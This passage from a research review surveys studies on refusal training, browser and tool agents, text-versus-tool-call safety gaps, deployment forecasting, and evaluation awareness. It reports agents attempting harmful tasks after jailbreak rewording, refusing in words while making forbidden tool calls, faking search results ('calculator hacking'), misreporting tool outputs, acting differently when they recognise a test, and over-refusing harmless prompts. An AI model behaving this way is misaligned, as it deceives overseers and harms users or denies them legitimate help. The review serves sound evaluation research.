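Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, compared how well safety training works on prompts similar to the training prompts and on prompts unlike them. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusal behavior other developers had removed, and tested them on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI.

Kumar and colleagues took their training data from two public collections of paired responses, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Many of the labels were unsuitable for teaching refusal. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had only picked the less harmful response in each pair. The researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840.

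They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the safe response to a prompt x more likely and the unsafe one less likely, compared with a fixed reference model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(safe | x) / π_ref(safe | x)) − log(π(unsafe | x) / π_ref(unsafe | x))])

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, σ is the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two models.

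Their own method is a curriculum that orders the training pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the untrained model's response is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, and each stage introduces harder pairs gradually, with half of them in use after a quarter of the steps. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

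To check that the test prompts really differed, they ran a classifier two-sample test:

1. Convert every training and test prompt into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. Take equal numbers of each and train a simple classifier to tell which set a prompt came from.
3. Measure its AUC (the same measure as AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5) on prompts that it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat the test on two random halves of the training set, as a control.

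The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI, compared with 0.503 for the control. A second way of representing the prompts gave similar results.

This is strong evidence that the sets differ, but not that they differ in ways that matter for refusal. AdvBench's requests are all imperatives, for example, so a classifier might recognise them by grammar alone. The test can also miss a small number of copies. If a share p of the test prompts were copies and the classifier separated all the others perfectly, the AUC would be about 1 − p/2, so HEx-PHI's AUC of 0.964 is compatible with up to 7% copies. Some overlap is plausible because HEx-PHI and PKU-SafeRLHF both come partly from the same collection of Anthropic test prompts. A two-sample test therefore works best alongside a search for near-duplicates.

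### What the curriculum study found

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs from the training data for which the model gave the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one.

| Order of training | Accuracy on held-out pairs, % | AdvBench unsafe, % | SORRY-Bench unsafe, % | HEx-PHI unsafe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
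| No training | – | 94.4 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| Random | 86.1 | 45.9 | 35.2 | 33.3 |
| Fixed, easy to hard | 86.3 | 41.2 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| One stage, gradually harder | 86.0 | 17.1 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Three stages, random within each | 89.2 | 36.4 | 34.0 | 31.9 |
| Three stages, gradually harder | 88.8 | 9.7 | 18.4 | 11.8 |

All five methods had similar accuracy on pairs like those in training, but their unsafe rates on AdvBench ranged from 9.7% to 45.9%. The most accurate method had one of the highest unsafe rates, and the least accurate had the second lowest. Testing only on held-out training data would not have revealed these differences.

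Averaged across the three models, the rate of unsafe responses to the new prompts fell from about 85% before training to 23.5% after training in random order and 9.9% after training with the full curriculum. Even training in random order therefore carried over to a large extent. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure unsafe responses to prompts from the training distribution, so the share of the gain that carried over is unknown.

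Kumar and colleagues also sorted the prompts by type of harm. Rare categories, each less than 5% of the training prompts, made up 39% of the test prompts. Using the curriculum instead of a random order cut the unsafe rate from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. The curriculum therefore helped about equally in both groups, with proportional reductions of 75% and 73%, although Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the drop in percentage points was nearly twice as large in the rare categories (22.2 against 12.1). The rare categories did appear in training, so this isn't a test of unseen topics.

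Earlier research found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. The curriculum also made unsafe text less likely much later in the response. This may explain why attacks that supply the opening of a harmful response succeeded less often. On Qwen3-8B, their success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. Training can therefore change more than a stock opening phrase, even without teaching the model to reason about a policy.

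The new training may have partly restored old behaviour, because the models had received safety training before other developers removed their refusals. Over-refusal stayed below 2% on XSTest, but other models have refused far more of the harmless prompts in newer tests. Results also varied between training runs. With a random order, Qwen3-8B's AdvBench rate had a standard deviation of 10.3 points across three runs, so the result of a single run could easily be misleading.

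A larger training set didn't help by itself. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45,175 pairs from another dataset, BeaverTails. After random-order training on these pairs, Llama 3 8B had an average unsafe rate of 72.2%, compared with 22.2% after training on the smaller set. The larger set was noisier and contained only 4,617 different prompts, so either noise or limited variety could explain the difference.

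### Training on a single topic

A stricter test of transfer is to train on one topic and test on others. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*, September 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while it wrote its own reasoning, much as in ThinkSafe. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. On HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which mostly concern other harms, the average unsafe rate fell from 26.26% to 0.14%.

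Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74% at the same time. In the earlier bell-curve picture, a model that became cautious enough to refuse 74% of harmless prompts, without getting better at telling them from harmful ones, would answer fewer than 0.1% of harmful prompts. This calculation is rough because it treats every response as either a refusal or unsafe, but it shows that extra caution alone could account for the entire gain on the other topics.

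Harmless training examples reduced over-refusal, especially when the model had written the answers itself. In one comparison, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when Qwen3-8B was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, though unsafe responses rose modestly.

López-Ávila and colleagues also tested how well the model distinguishes harmful political prompts from harmless ones. They built 1,539 pairs of prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something harmless. Adding about 5,000 similar harmless prompts to the training data cut refusal of the harmless prompts in these pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusal of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%, so J, the difference between the two refusal rates, rose from 0.59 to 0.84.

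This is a much better result than a lower unsafe rate alone, because it shows the model became more selective. However, the test pairs came from an earlier version of the same prompt generator, and the researchers hadn't completed a search for near-duplicates. The model may have learned how this generator words harmless political requests, which might not help with requests people write.

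## Does refusal in conversation predict refusal when the model can use tools?

Refusal in conversation doesn't reliably predict refusal when a model can use tools. In a 2024 study, GPT-4o complied with 12 of 100 harmful requests as a chatbot but attempted 74 of them when it controlled a web browser. Chat tests are more useful for ranking models by how readily they carry out harmful tasks, provided the tests include jailbreaks.

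### From answers to actions

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening web pages or changing records in a database. The model receives a description of each tool along with the user's request. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that gives the tool's name and inputs. The software runs the call and returns the result, and the model makes another call or writes its final reply.

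When a model can use tools, the harm may lie in what it does, even if its text is innocuous. A harmful task can also consist of steps that each look harmless. Trying one password after another on a stranger's account, for example, is a series of login attempts, each of which could look like ordinary help with logging in. The input also differs from that in a conversation, because the request comes with tool descriptions, the contents of web pages and often an instruction to use the tools.

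Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they can use a browser. Their test set, BrowserART, has 100 harmful behaviours, each in a chat version and a browser version. For example, one chat version asks for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. The researchers took 54 of the behaviours from HarmBench and another chat benchmark, AirBench, and wrote the rest. To avoid real damage, they built imitation websites for 77 of the 100.

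The scorer counts attempts whether or not they succeed, so an agent doesn't appear safer just because it is less capable. For harmful text, a judge model evaluates what the agent typed. For most other behaviours it evaluates the list of the agent's actions, and for ten of them a program counts events, such as more than three login attempts.

In the study's later version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), the attack success rate against GPT-4o without any jailbreak rises from 12% in chat to 74% when the model acts as an agent. When people reworded the requests, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and an agent built on the reasoning model o1-preview attempted 63.

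The tools alone may not explain the 62-point gap. The browser versions also name recipients and websites, and the agent's software adds its own instructions. Either change could lower refusal, as rewording does in chat. A company that deploys the agent still gets all of these changes at once.

Other comparisons also found that models complied with more harmful requests when they acted as agents, though the size of the increase varied. Capital One's *Why are web AI agents more vulnerable than standalone LLMs?* compares web agents with the models they are built on. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the agent in that study failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the model refused on its own. The survey also describes a study of coding agents in which the attack success rate rose by a factor of 1.6 on average, compared with about six for GPT-4o in the browser.

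### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

An agent can also refuse in its reply after taking the forbidden action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens by scoring a model's text and tool calls separately within the same run.

The researchers gave six models simulated jobs in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field has four or five simulated tools, with personal data planted in their results. Each field also has nine scenarios. In seven, the user asks for something forbidden, using a jailbreak in five of them. The other two are legitimate requests.

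Every scenario ran with three system prompts. The neutral prompt tells the model to help the user with the available tools. The safety prompt adds that the model should check authorisation before any tool call and explain why if it can't comply. The tool-encouraging prompt adds that the model should always call tools first and use all of them.

A run is tool-safe if the model attempts no forbidden tool call. It is text-safe if the final reply contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data. The benchmark's main measure, GAP, is the share of runs that are text-safe but not tool-safe. A program with fixed rules checks the calls, and a phrase search detects refusals. The phrase search is a smaller weakness here than in some studies, because it agreed with a judge model 97.1% of the time and most of its errors were missed refusals.

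The table covers the forbidden requests, with about 750 runs for each model and prompt.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral, % | Forbidden call, safety, % | Forbidden call, tool-encouraging, % | GAP, neutral, % | GAP, safety, % | GAP, tool-encouraging, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 84 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 76 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
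| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 75 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 85 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

With the safety prompt, the model both refused and made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. A low GAP doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses has a GAP of zero.

The share of text refusals that came with a forbidden tool call is a better guide to whether to trust a refusal. With the safety prompt, this share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. With the tool-encouraging prompt, it was 7.2% for Claude, 34.3% for Grok, 53.2% for GLM and 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

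These shares need to be compared with how often each model made forbidden calls in general. GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs in which it refused and, calculating from the published rates, in about 87% of the others, so knowing that it refused barely helps predict whether it made one. Grok made a forbidden call in 34.3% of the runs in which it refused, compared with 76% of all its runs, so a forbidden call was much less likely when it refused. For most of the models, text safety transfers in part to tool-call safety, although Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that it does not transfer.

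The experiment also has no condition without tools. It compares two outputs of the same agent, so it can't show how often these models would have refused the same requests in conversation, or whether those refusals carry over to tool use.

The scored reply comes after all the tool calls, so a model may look up a record, realise that it is confidential, and then refuse to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira say that the 167 cases with exactly one forbidden call are hard to explain as exploration, but a model that changed its mind could also make one call and then refuse. Reading a record and keeping it private may do little harm, whereas an export or a deletion has already happened by the time the model refuses.

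### Safe judgement or avoiding tools?

Claude's lead is open to dispute. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time, and Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's advantage to avoiding tools. However, four of the six fields forbid any call to a data-access tool. Making no calls is a correct refusal there, so leaving out those runs removes most of the successes. A fairer check would be how often Claude used tools to complete the legitimate requests.

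DeepSeek's results are a clearer case of avoidance. When the prompt encouraged tool use, its rate of forbidden calls fell from 79% to 50%, its average number of calls fell from 3.4 to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. DeepSeek also triggered the rules for forbidden calls on 14.2% of legitimate requests, compared with at most 4.5% for any other model.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that text and tool calls depend on partly separate processes inside the model, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. They acknowledge that their data can't confirm this. The safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models, by 15 to 42 percentage points, so written rules do affect tool calls.

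Some failures look more like bad reasoning than a model saying one thing and doing another. In one trace, Claude identified a jailbreak, decided not to help bypass security, and then requested four sets of live credentials because it reasoned that the system's access controls would block anything improper, which they did in that run. A rough keyword classifier put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe traces in this category, where the model notes a risk and goes ahead. Blocking forbidden calls kept personal data out of many replies but didn't detectably reduce how often models attempted the calls.

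### Which chat tests predict behaviour as an agent?

An audit from July 2026 comes closer to comparing chat scores with agent scores across many models. Wang and colleagues, whose study *Safety, or Just Capability?* came up earlier, examined four tests for agents:

- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task with several steps the agent completes.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo.
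- R-Judge asks a model to label stored records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe.

The table gives scores for five of the 18 models that completed the other three tests. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model classified as harmless.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
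| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe. The correlation between scores on these two tests was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

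R-Judge's official score has the same flaw as a refusal rate reported without harmless requests. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that calls every record unsafe gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower.

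The strongest link was between AgentHarm and a chat test in which Wang and colleagues put 50 StrongREJECT prompts inside each of three published jailbreak templates. They ranked 19 models on both tests and on a combination of two knowledge tests. They then removed the part of each safety ranking that the knowledge ranking could predict. What was left of the two safety rankings had a correlation of +0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

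Wang and colleagues call this convergent evidence, meaning that two tests of the same thing agree. The correlation supports reading both tests as measures of whether a model complies with harmful requests, but it doesn't show that either measures safety in general. AgentHarm had an adjusted correlation of only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and an unadjusted correlation of −0.33 with InjecAgent.

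The chat test also had to be hard enough to separate the models. With a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused everything, and the correlation with AgentHarm fell to +0.50. With XSTest's unsafe prompts, which contain no jailbreak, the correlation was +0.24 across 17 models. Every model refused at least 83% of those prompts, so their scores varied little. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but this result gives no reason to trust refusal scores on prompts without jailbreaks as a predictor of refusal when models use tools.

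The +0.72 correlation may partly reflect weak models scoring well on both benchmarks, since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe and StrongREJECT treats incoherent answers in much the same way. Adjusting for knowledge reduces this problem, but knowledge tests don't measure skill with tools. The correlation also leaves out two models that had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, it would have been +0.46, and its interval would have included zero.

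### Changing the software around the model

Gringras (March 2026, revised October) asked six models the same questions, both directly and through three scaffolds. A scaffold is the software and prompts that surround a model. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first draft. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, answers them in separate calls, and combines the answers.

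Across 60,112 scored responses, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in whether a response was safe, and the scaffold explained 0.5%. This comparison can mislead because benchmarks differ in difficulty, which alone gives them a large share of the variation. When answering directly, models gave the safe answer to 90.8% of questions on a bias test but only 33.8% on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A small average effect can also hide large effects in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

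Gringras's estimate of 0.251 for the reliability of a combined score, mentioned earlier, comes from generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to the models and parts due to the conditions of testing. For four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the standard coefficient is

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(rest)/16]

V(model) is the variance of the models' long-run average scores. V(model × benchmark) is large if the models' ranking changes between benchmarks, and V(model × scaffold) is large if it changes between scaffolds. G is 1 if the combined score reflects only stable differences between models and 0 if it reflects none.

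Based on the published variance, the stable differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the error in the combined score. Most of that error comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. Gringras estimates that even 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G only to 0.51. But the calculation uses just five models, because one lacked data for a benchmark, and the true reliability could be anywhere from zero to very good.

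Only one of the four benchmarks tests refusal. The others cover bias, truthfulness and sycophancy, so a low G doesn't mean that refusal is unstable. The refusal test combines 375 harmless prompts and 125 harmful ones from XSTest and OR-Bench, and counts a response as safe if the model answers a harmless prompt or refuses a harmful one. The multi-agent scaffold barely changed this score, ReAct lowered it by 5.2 points, and map-reduce raised it by 6.7.

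The gain from map-reduce isn't clearly an improvement in safety, because three-quarters of the prompts are harmless and a model can score higher by refusing less. Over-refusal fell by 13.7 points on average, but Llama 4's refusal of harmful prompts also dropped, from 94.4% to 83.2%. That drop is consistent with the concern that a model may fail to detect the harm in a request after software splits it up.

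The ReAct result is even weaker evidence about harmful actions. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt itself, which could do little damage, and about a quarter of the runs used one.

### Who can rely on a chat score?

A regulator who sets a minimum refusal rate based on chat tests needs models to refuse about as often when they act as agents, but the browser study shows that the two rates can differ widely. The size of the gap for current models is unclear, because GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and the newer models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested have no matching chat scores.

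A company that mainly fears deliberate misuse could use a chat test with several jailbreaks as a first filter, because it only needs to rank the models. It should test hidden instructions separately, since the jailbreak scores had an adjusted correlation of +0.21 with InjecAgent scores, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 21 models.

In *Mind the GAP*, DeepSeek made the most forbidden tool calls of the six models with the neutral prompt but the second fewest with the prompt that encouraged tool use. This gives a hospital or law firm more reason to test its own configuration, with its own system prompt, and to record tool calls as well as replies. None of these studies followed agents that served real users, so they do not show how well test results predict behaviour in real traffic.

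None of the studies trained a model, so they did not test whether training a model to refuse in chat also improves its behaviour with tools. The benefit of Cartagena and Teixeira's safety prompt is only weak evidence on this question, because the prompt explicitly told the models what to check before calling a tool.

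## Do refusal tests predict what a model does in real use?

Refusal tests poorly predict how often a model gives harmful responses in real use, but they are of some use in predicting whether a new model will do better or worse than the last one. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which forecast how its own models would behave and checked the forecasts after release. One reason tests can mislead is that a model may recognise that its input is probably a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Models often refuse more when their reasoning mentions a test, but these mentions probably account for only a small part of most refusal scores.

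### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a way to forecast a model's behaviour from real conversations instead of a fixed list of requests. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, without identifying details, and cut each one off just after a user's message.
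2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have a judge model apply them. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine include making up facts and misreporting what a tool returned. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made their forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

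The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, programs that call the model directly, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. People who plan to misuse a model may be more likely to opt out, so harmful requests could be rarer in the sample than in all traffic.

### Scores in system cards

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that come with new models, already include a test made from real conversations. The test, called "Challenging Prompts", uses user messages that caused earlier models to misbehave. For each category, the card gives the share of responses without disallowed content. The table instead shows the share with disallowed content and compares it with Williams and colleagues' rates from real use. The arrows run from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

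| Category | Challenging Prompts, unsafe, % | Real use, unsafe per 100,000 responses | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0 → 21.0 | 56.0 → 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Violence | 9.1 → 16.9 | 11.4 → 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Sexual content | 3.9 → 6.7 | 88.7 → 110.2 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 2.1 → 5.7 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9 → 3.4 | 7.2 → 12.3 | 7.9 |
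| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1 → 2.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.7 → 1.3 | 5.0 → 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7 → 0.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |

The failure rate on test prompts doesn't carry over to real use. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 21.0% of its responses to the Challenging Prompts, more than 300 times the 0.063% rate in real use. A large gap is expected because OpenAI chose prompts that had caused failures. But the ratio is about 60 for sexual content and over 1,200 for violence, so no single factor converts one rate into the other.

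A model can also score perfectly on a test and still fail in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the unsafe rate on the Challenging Prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

System cards are also hard to compare over time. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's scores because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the original card. A reader who compared the two published cards could have mistaken a change in scoring for a change in the model.

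### Will the new model be better or worse?

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about exact rates than about whether a problem will become more common. The nine content categories and three changes of model give 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

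Half of the Challenging Prompts' errors are ties. Every model scored 0.0% unsafe on the extremism prompts in this set, so the test predicted no change at any of the three releases, and Williams and colleagues count each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16 of 27. Without extremism, those figures are 17 of 24 and 16 of 24.

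The simulation therefore predicts direction better mostly because of one category in which the older test, the Challenging Prompts, no longer produced any failures. This is a weakness of the older test, because the simulation's large sample of ordinary conversations reveals changes that the older test misses. But where the Challenging Prompts still produced some failures, they predicted direction almost as well as the simulation. The evidence on extremism is also limited, because a rate of 2 per 100,000 means only about four responses in a sample of 200,000.

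Both methods predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1, but the rate in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

### Is the simulation better than assuming no change?

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that their simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was no better on average (p = 0.66), although it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 content categories, it did better in 7, and the two forecasts were nearly level overall, based on a calculation from the published scores.

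They point out that the simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, nobody knows in advance which categories those will be, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that factor in every one.

The study's headline correlation has a similar problem. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are far more common than others, and common ones tend to stay common, so assuming that nothing changed also gives a high correlation. The correlation calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for that assumption.

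The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high. Calculator hacking isn't a failure to refuse, and the forecasts for disallowed content were much closer, with the worst, for extremism, too low by a factor of about 3.5. But eight of the 11 content forecasts were too low and two were too high, so a developer who relied on them would usually have expected fewer harmful responses than users received.

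To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test software and the live service rather than from using older conversations. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This matches the earlier evidence from agents and biology questions that the software around a model can change its behaviour.

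The statistical results are also fragile. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, then improved the software after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, still without seeing the outcomes. The new forecasts beat those from the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake that had made the older test look worse than it was. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, and they say the result should no longer count as confirmatory.

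The rate in real use also changes over time. For the typical category, it varied more between weeks with the same model than between models, so even a perfect forecast for one fortnight could be wrong for the next. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may account for part of this variation.

### Disallowed content and refusal

These rates measure how often a model produces disallowed content, which isn't the same as how often it fails to refuse. For a category such as violent wrongdoing, the two are related roughly by

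rate in real use = h × u

where h is the share of user messages that ask for such content and u is the share of those requests that get it. GPT-5.4's rate for violent wrongdoing was 15.9 per 100,000. If one message in 1,000 asks for such help, the model gave it in about 16% of those cases. If one in 100 asks, it did so in 1.6%. Williams and colleagues don't report h, so their results can't confirm or contradict a refusal rate from HarmBench or any other list.

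They also don't measure over-refusal, so a lower rate after release could mean better judgement or just more refusals, and refusal discrimination (J) can't be calculated for real use.

OpenAI studied only its own models, with its own graders. Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the two comparable, but it hides some errors. If the grader misses half of all hateful responses both before and after release, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are wrong.

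The method also can't replace tests of rare and severe harms. If a model gives catastrophic help once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. FORTRESS and similar lists of prompts are still necessary because they test requests for such help directly, though their scores don't show how often people make those requests.

### Public conversations as a substitute

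Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, which contains a million public conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI reasoning models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. They graded the responses in 19 categories and compared the rates with those from recent private traffic.

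The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65. Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions surprisingly accurate, and they are good for conversations two to three years old. But they are also imprecise, with about 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. A prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 would be compatible with an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

The ranking of models carried over moderately well from WildChat to private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five models in each of 18 categories, once by their WildChat rates and once by their rates in private traffic. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which is about what results from swapping the safest and third-safest of five models. The average is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002), but a buyer choosing between two similar models could easily pick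 the wrong one. In a related analysis, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The predictions were much worse for six categories tied to agents and tools, such as misreporting what a tool returned. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure can't be typical, because they also report an average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. The two numbers must come from different ways of averaging the errors, and a few extreme misses may dominate the first. Still, it makes sense that old chats predict tool use poorly, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

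Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from different companies. They had 15 models respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behavior. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings of these models had a correlation of 0.97, even though the WildChat prompts came from everyday chats.

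This is the strongest agreement between natural and artificial prompts in any of these studies, but it concerns general misbehaviour rather than refusal. The models also came out at different times, and if newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank them alike. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals. An OpenAI model acting as judge could also favour OpenAI's models.

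None of this work compares reasoning models with instruction-following ones on private traffic, though the small WildChat test described earlier found little difference between them.

### Can models tell tests from real conversations?

A test would be misleading if models recognised it and behaved better than usual, and tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from a real user. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from six groups of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. None of the six groups was a standard list of harmful requests, so the result may not hold for refusal benchmarks.

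*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on a mixture of test records and real ones, and found weaker recognition. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Instruction training improved recognition by 0.05 to 0.17, while switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models made almost no difference. When the researchers also varied the format, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions, the best score fell to 0.622, so many models had evidently been recognising a record's format rather than its purpose.

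Recognizing a test may change whether a model refuses. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 HarmBench requests, with and without an added statement about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

Mentioning a grader and claiming that the situation was real lowered compliance by about the same amount. If models behaved well only because they were being tested, only the mention of a grader should have lowered it. Perhaps either statement makes a model treat a request more seriously. This result doesn't support the paper's broader claim that test scores are an upper limit on how safely models behave in use.

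The result here also depended on the scorer. When a search for fixed phrases replaced the judge model, compliance appeared to stay between 17% and 18% in all three conditions.

### Does refusal rise when the model mentions a test?

Reasoning models sometimes write in their traces that the user may be testing them. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, compared refusal rates with and without such remarks. They gave Qwen3-32B the 55 FORTRESS prompts that produced the most such remarks, sampled 500 responses to each, and had a judge model sort the responses by what the model wrote about a test in its trace.

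| What the trace said | Share of responses, % | Refused, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 65.1 | 34.7 |
| The user is testing its abilities | 10.4 | 42.6 |
| The user is testing its safety | 10.9 | 79.8 |
| Both | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 4.0 | 77.2 |

Refusal was far more common when the trace mentioned a safety test than when it mentioned a test of ability. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" would hide this difference.

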